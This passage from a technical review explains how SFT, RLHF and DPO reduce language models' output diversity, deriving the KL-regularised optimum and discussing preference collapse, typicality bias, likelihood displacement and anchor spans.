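Suppose people open an answer in four equally common ways, which gives 2 bits of entropy. A teacher model uses one of these openings 85% of the time and each of the others 5%. A student model that reproduces these frequencies has only 0.85 bits of entropy at that point. Adding a second teacher adds little entropy. If half the examples come from each teacher, the mixture has at most 1 bit more entropy per answer than the two teachers have on average, which is at most 0.002 bits per token over a 500-token answer.

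The SFT data for Olmo 3's Think line come close to this case, because two reasoning models wrote them. Karouzos and colleagues found that diversity fell on all 15 tasks, which they attribute to the similarity of the example answers. The Think line lost the most diversity on questions about contested values (78%) and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (79%). After SFT, the model kept 36% of the base model's diversity on school mathematics, where it got 92% of answers right, and 54% on harder geometry problems, where it got half right. Easy problems often have one standard solution, which both reasoning models probably used. The extra wrong answers in geometry also add diversity.

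*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno linked a stock story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model. This is direct evidence that training examples can cause repetitive output, but it doesn't show how much of the overall fall in entropy has the same cause.

SFT can also broaden a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compared the diversity of models' outputs with that of target data. Depending on the model and the dataset, the outputs were either less varied or more varied than the target, and fine-tuning could bring them closer to it in both cases. The log-loss argument predicts this, because entropy should fall when the examples are narrower than the model's output and rise when they are broader. The argument also fits the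 second round of SFT in Olmo 3's Instruct line, which used more sources and raised diversity.

### The optimum of the RLHF objective

RLHF maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model after SFT. We can work out exactly which distribution does this best. For a prompt $x$, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

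where $Z$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the last KL divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity to describe RLHF as moving a model towards a fixed target distribution.

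The table shows the optimum for a prompt with three possible answers.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 bits |
| Rewards 1, 0.5, 0 with β = 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.91 bits |
| Rewards 0, 0.5, 1 with β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.58 bits |
| Rewards 0, 0.5, 1 with β = 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits |

In the second row, the three reference probabilities are multiplied by $e^2$, $e^1$ and $e^0$, which gives 3.69, 0.82 and 0.20. Dividing by their sum, 4.71, gives the probabilities in the table. The answer that was already most likely gets the highest reward, so entropy falls.

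In the third row, the rarest answer has the highest reward, and the optimum is more even than the reference, so the objective doesn't necessarily concentrate probability. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* gives a similar example in which the reward is higher for outputs that the reference produces too rarely, and the optimum exactly recovers a target with two separate peaks. But when $\beta$ is small, as in the last row, the highest-scoring answer gets almost all the probability, however rare it was in the reference.

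*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the KL penalty into two parts:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)]$$

The first part rewards entropy, and the second rewards text that is likely under the reference model. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. This guarantee is weak because that probability can still be very small. In the last row of the table, Answer 1 would appear about once in 9,000 samples.

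### When does one answer take almost everything?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, worked out when this optimum gives all the good answers a high probability. They compare two answers, which makes $Z$ cancel out:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

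Small differences in reward can produce enormous differences in probability. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model, and their rewards differ by 0.1. With $\beta = 0.001$, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the better answer becomes $e^{100}$ (more than $10^{43}$) times as likely as the other. The optimum then effectively has a single mode.

When two answers have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. This is usual in RLVR, where every correct answer gets 1 and every wrong answer gets 0. If Answers 1 and 2 in the table were correct and Answer 3 was wrong, a very small $\beta$ would give the correct answers probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. Entropy would fall from 1.49 to 0.95 bits because the wrong answer's probability would fall to almost zero. But if the reference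 model used one correct method 1,000 times as often as another, the optimal policy would keep that imbalance.

If two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, $\beta$ determines which is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a case where the more familiar answer had a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely only when $\beta$ is about 0.13. In the simulation, the familiar answer dominated at 0.15 and the rarer one at 0.10.

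One correction is to raise the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely produces, so that all good answers are equally probable at the optimum. Training language models on these adjusted rewards improved quality and diversity, which suggests that the shape of the optimum matters in practice.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that developers must tune carefully. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that a model gains less from repeating a common success. The two papers attribute the collapse to different parts of the objective, but both imply that a weak KL penalty gives little protection.

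The optimum shows only the direction of training, and a real run may stop far short of it. Average diversity barely changed during Olmo 3's RLVR stage, even though the stage had no KL penalty to limit narrowing. On school mathematics, however, the Instruct line lost diversity equal to 37% of the base model's during this stage.

### Preference collapse

People often disagree about which answer is better. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) begins with a case where 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. An accurate reward model gives the first answer a slightly higher reward. Maximising reward alone would then make the language model choose that answer every time.

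The KL penalty prevents this, but the result still doesn't match the raters' split. Under the standard assumption that reward differences determine the odds of raters preferring one answer to another, and with $\beta = 1$, the tuned model's relative probability for answer A is

$$p_{\mathrm{tuned}}(A) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)\,p_{\mathrm{raters}}(A)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)\,p_{\mathrm{raters}}(A) + p_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)\,p_{\mathrm{raters}}(B)}$$

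If the reference model chooses A over B 90% of the time and raters are evenly divided, the tuned model also chooses A 90% of the time. If 70% of raters prefer B, the tuned model still chooses A 79% of the time. With the same raters and a reference model that chooses A 99% of the time, the tuned model chooses A 98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, where the minority answer practically disappears, preference collapse. It can happen even if the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly.

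Xiao and colleagues looked for the disappearance of minority opinions in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B by generating pairs of answers to the same prompts. The reference models usually assigned nearly all of a pair's probability to one answer, while the reward models divided it more evenly. This is weak evidence that minority opinions disappear, because small differences per token compound over a long answer. If two 200-token answers differ by only 0.05 bits of surprisal per token, one is about 1,000 times as likely as the other, even if both express the same view. Xiao and colleagues also suspect that differences in answer length produce the extreme ratios.

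Their perplexity results bear more directly on the predictability of machine text. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which removes the incentive to produce text that is likely under the reference model. Llama-2-7B's own text had a perplexity of 7.15 with this change and 5.48 with the standard penalty, a difference of 0.38 bits per token. So favouring text that is likely under the reference model can itself make the tuned model's text more predictable.

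Some of that predictability comes from coherence. With the entropy bonus, OPT-1.3B's perplexity rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under the standard penalty. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the reward model did not reliably penalise meaningless text. They therefore restricted the pure entropy bonus to answers with reasonably high probability under the reference model. The mismatch with the reward model's preferences was still smaller than under standard RLHF, by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

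### Raters' taste for familiar text

The reward may also favour predictable text directly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they prefer conventional text even when it is no better. They cite psychological research in which people liked things more after repeated exposure and judged easily processed statements to be more truthful. Their model of the reward is

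$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

plus a noise term, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. In the RLHF optimum, the extra term becomes $\exp(\alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} / \beta)$, which equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. Multiplying it by the $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ already in the formula gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

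Among equally good answers, only the first factor matters. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 has the same effect as lowering the temperature to $1/(1 + \alpha/\beta)$. If $\alpha = \beta$, the power is 2, and the reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Entropy falls from 1.49 to 1.23 bits, although no answer is better than another. (This sharpens the probabilities of whole answers, while the usual temperature setting acts on one token at a time.)

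To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. Within these pairs, the answer that was more likely under a base model also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using GLM 4.5, so the association is very unlikely to be due to chance.

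Answers matched for correctness can still differ in other ways. A clear, complete and grammatical answer may be both more helpful and more predictable, so some of the raters' apparent bias toward predictable answers may be a reasonable judgement of quality. The raters' reasons hardly matter for perplexity, because a reward that rises with predictability would concentrate the model's probability either way.

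The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, but the researchers estimated $\alpha$ from log probabilities per token. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives a power of 6.7, which would be extreme sharpening. If the bonus instead applies to the average log probability per token, the power for a 200-token answer is only 1.03.

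Zhang and colleagues also found that they could restore much of the lost variety by asking the model for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. In creative writing, this prompt increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Post-trained models can evidently still produce much of the variety they normally leave out. This doesn't show that typicality bias is the cause, though, since the prompt might work just as well if SFT had narrowed the output.

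### Side effects of DPO

DPO trains a model to widen the gap between the log probabilities of a preferred and a rejected answer. The gap can widen even if both fall, as long as the rejected answer's falls faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability.

Training a model to prefer one answer to another can make the preferred answer less likely, even with a single prompt and one-token answers. In OLMo-1B, training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the average probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and greatly increased that of "Yes". In Llama-3-8B, training it to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

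The cause is how the model represents tokens internally. For example, if "Yes" were at +1 on a scale of agreement, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2, training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" would push it towards agreement. "No" would become more likely relative to "Never", but the probability of "Yes" would rise most. Razin and colleagues found that longer answers with similar internal representations cause the same problem. In one experiment, preference training intended to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

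Likelihood displacement moves probability away from the preferred answer, but this does not necessarily concentrate it. If a token starts with probability 0.99 and some of that spreads over several variants, entropy rises. The related squeezing effect narrows the distribution more directly.

When training lowers the probability of one token, the probabilities of the others must rise by the same total amount. In a single gradient step, the rejected token's score falls and every other token's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the score of the most likely of these rises most. The table shows one step for four tokens, using the same step size in both cases.

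| | A | B | C | D | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.34 bits |
| After rejecting D | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 1.15 bits |
| After rejecting A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.46 bits |

Rejecting the unlikely token D makes A more likely at the expense of B and C, although no rater objected to either. Rejecting the most likely token instead flattens the distribution. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains that squeezing becomes stronger when the rejected answer is already unlikely. Squeezing should therefore grow as DPO continues to make rejected answers less likely.

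*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) measured the effect in Pythia-410M, a small base model, using Anthropic's preference data. Standard DPO reduced the log probability of preferred answers by 11.9 and of rejected answers by 26.35. The most likely output gained 5.85, while the rest of the distribution lost 24.76. These are natural-log units, so a gain of 5.85 makes an output about 350 times as likely. That gain would lower surprisal by less than 0.1 bits per token if spread over 100 tokens.

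Squeezing can't be the main cause of narrowing in every pipeline, because PPO narrowed the RLHFlow/OpenRLHF model as much as DPO did without training on a fixed set of rejected answers. But squeezing could explain why iterative DPO narrowed that model less, since iterative DPO trains on answers the current model has just produced, which are less likely to have very low probabilities.

### Does post-training select paths the base model already has?

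If the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by $R$, no answer is more than $\exp(R/\beta)$ times as likely under the RLHF optimum as under the reference model. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is about 22,000. For highly predictable answers to make up half of the optimum's output, the reference model must then already produce them at least once in about 44,000 samples, on average. With $\beta = 0.001$, the limit is too high to matter. Post-training could therefore work largely by making existing kinds of answers more common.

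Yang and colleagues propose that base models can already produce low-entropy continuations, and that post-training steers them toward these through stylistic words such as "Sure". To test this, they had the base version of Llama-3-70B write most of each answer. Whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a single word. It did this mostly near the beginning of an answer, and the branching factor fell as the larger model continued.

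This "nudging" experiment shows that an unmodified base model can write predictable text when a smaller model supplies some of the words. Because the helper is smaller, its general ability probably isn't the reason. But it supplies words where the base model is least certain, so the procedure itself removes some of the hardest choices. Those words also mark the text as an answer, which reduces the base model's uncertainty about what kind of document comes next. Taking the words from another base model would show how much the assistant style matters.

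A chat template could work similarly. During post-training, its markers always come before an assistant's answer, so a model can learn to associate them with that narrow kind of text. This may be why templates reduce diversity, a finding Karouzos and colleagues credit to Yun and colleagues (2025). The template is unlikely to be the whole cause, because in tests by Cao and colleagues, instruction tuning also lowered entropy when models continued human-written openings.

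### Anchor spans and planning

Li and colleagues offer a different reason for the concentration. They argue that a model must be able to predict its own future text to write a long, coherent answer, and that RLHF therefore favours passages that the model can reliably build on.

Researchers collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts from Llama 2 70B and its RLHF version, using a stricter sampling rule for the base model so that both sets had similar overall diversity. For the RLHF model, the most common sequence of ten tokens for a prompt appeared in 60% of the answers on average, almost twice the base model's figure. About a quarter of the RLHF model's answers shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence.

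To see where the shared passages occurred, the researchers lined up the answers with a bioinformatics program. They defined an anchor span as a passage of at least 30 characters that appears at the same aligned position in at least 20% of the answers. For example, the RLHF model's answers about the differences between Python and JavaScript contained several identical spans in the same order, with more varied text in between. The overlap was greatest at the beginnings and ends of answers. The base model's answers had no comparable structure.

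Li and colleagues compare these spans to an outline. As further evidence of planning, they cite their linear predictors, which guess up to three further tokens from a model's activations. These were more accurate for the RLHF model when each model continued its own text. That difference would appear even without planning, because predictable text is easier to guess from almost any information. Three tokens are also far too few to show that a model has planned a paragraph.

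Li and colleagues draw their theoretical argument from reinforcement learning, where an agent that can choose its next state does at least as well as one that moves at random among the same states. A base model samples from a wide range of continuations, so it has little control over where its answer will lead. It is safer to return to a few passages that earned high rewards in the past. They therefore conclude that there may be a fundamental trade-off between acting towards a goal and predicting arbitrary text.

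Yang and colleagues report another possible sign of commitment to a path. They took answers from a reasoning model based on Llama 8B, kept the first part and generated new endings. Accuracy fell considerably when they restarted from the 25th or the 200th token. This is hard to interpret, because a new ending sampled in the same way should on average be as good as the original. The drop may therefore come from some other difference in the procedure.

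The anchor spans are clear evidence of concentration, but they don't establish that planning caused it. SFT on answers with standard openings and closings, or a reward that favours familiar passages, could produce the same pattern. Li and colleagues tested only RLHF models, so their results don't show whether the spans first appeared at SFT. Counting shared sequences after each training stage would answer that. Counting them in the nudged base model's answers would show whether a few stylistic words are enough to produce the whole outline.
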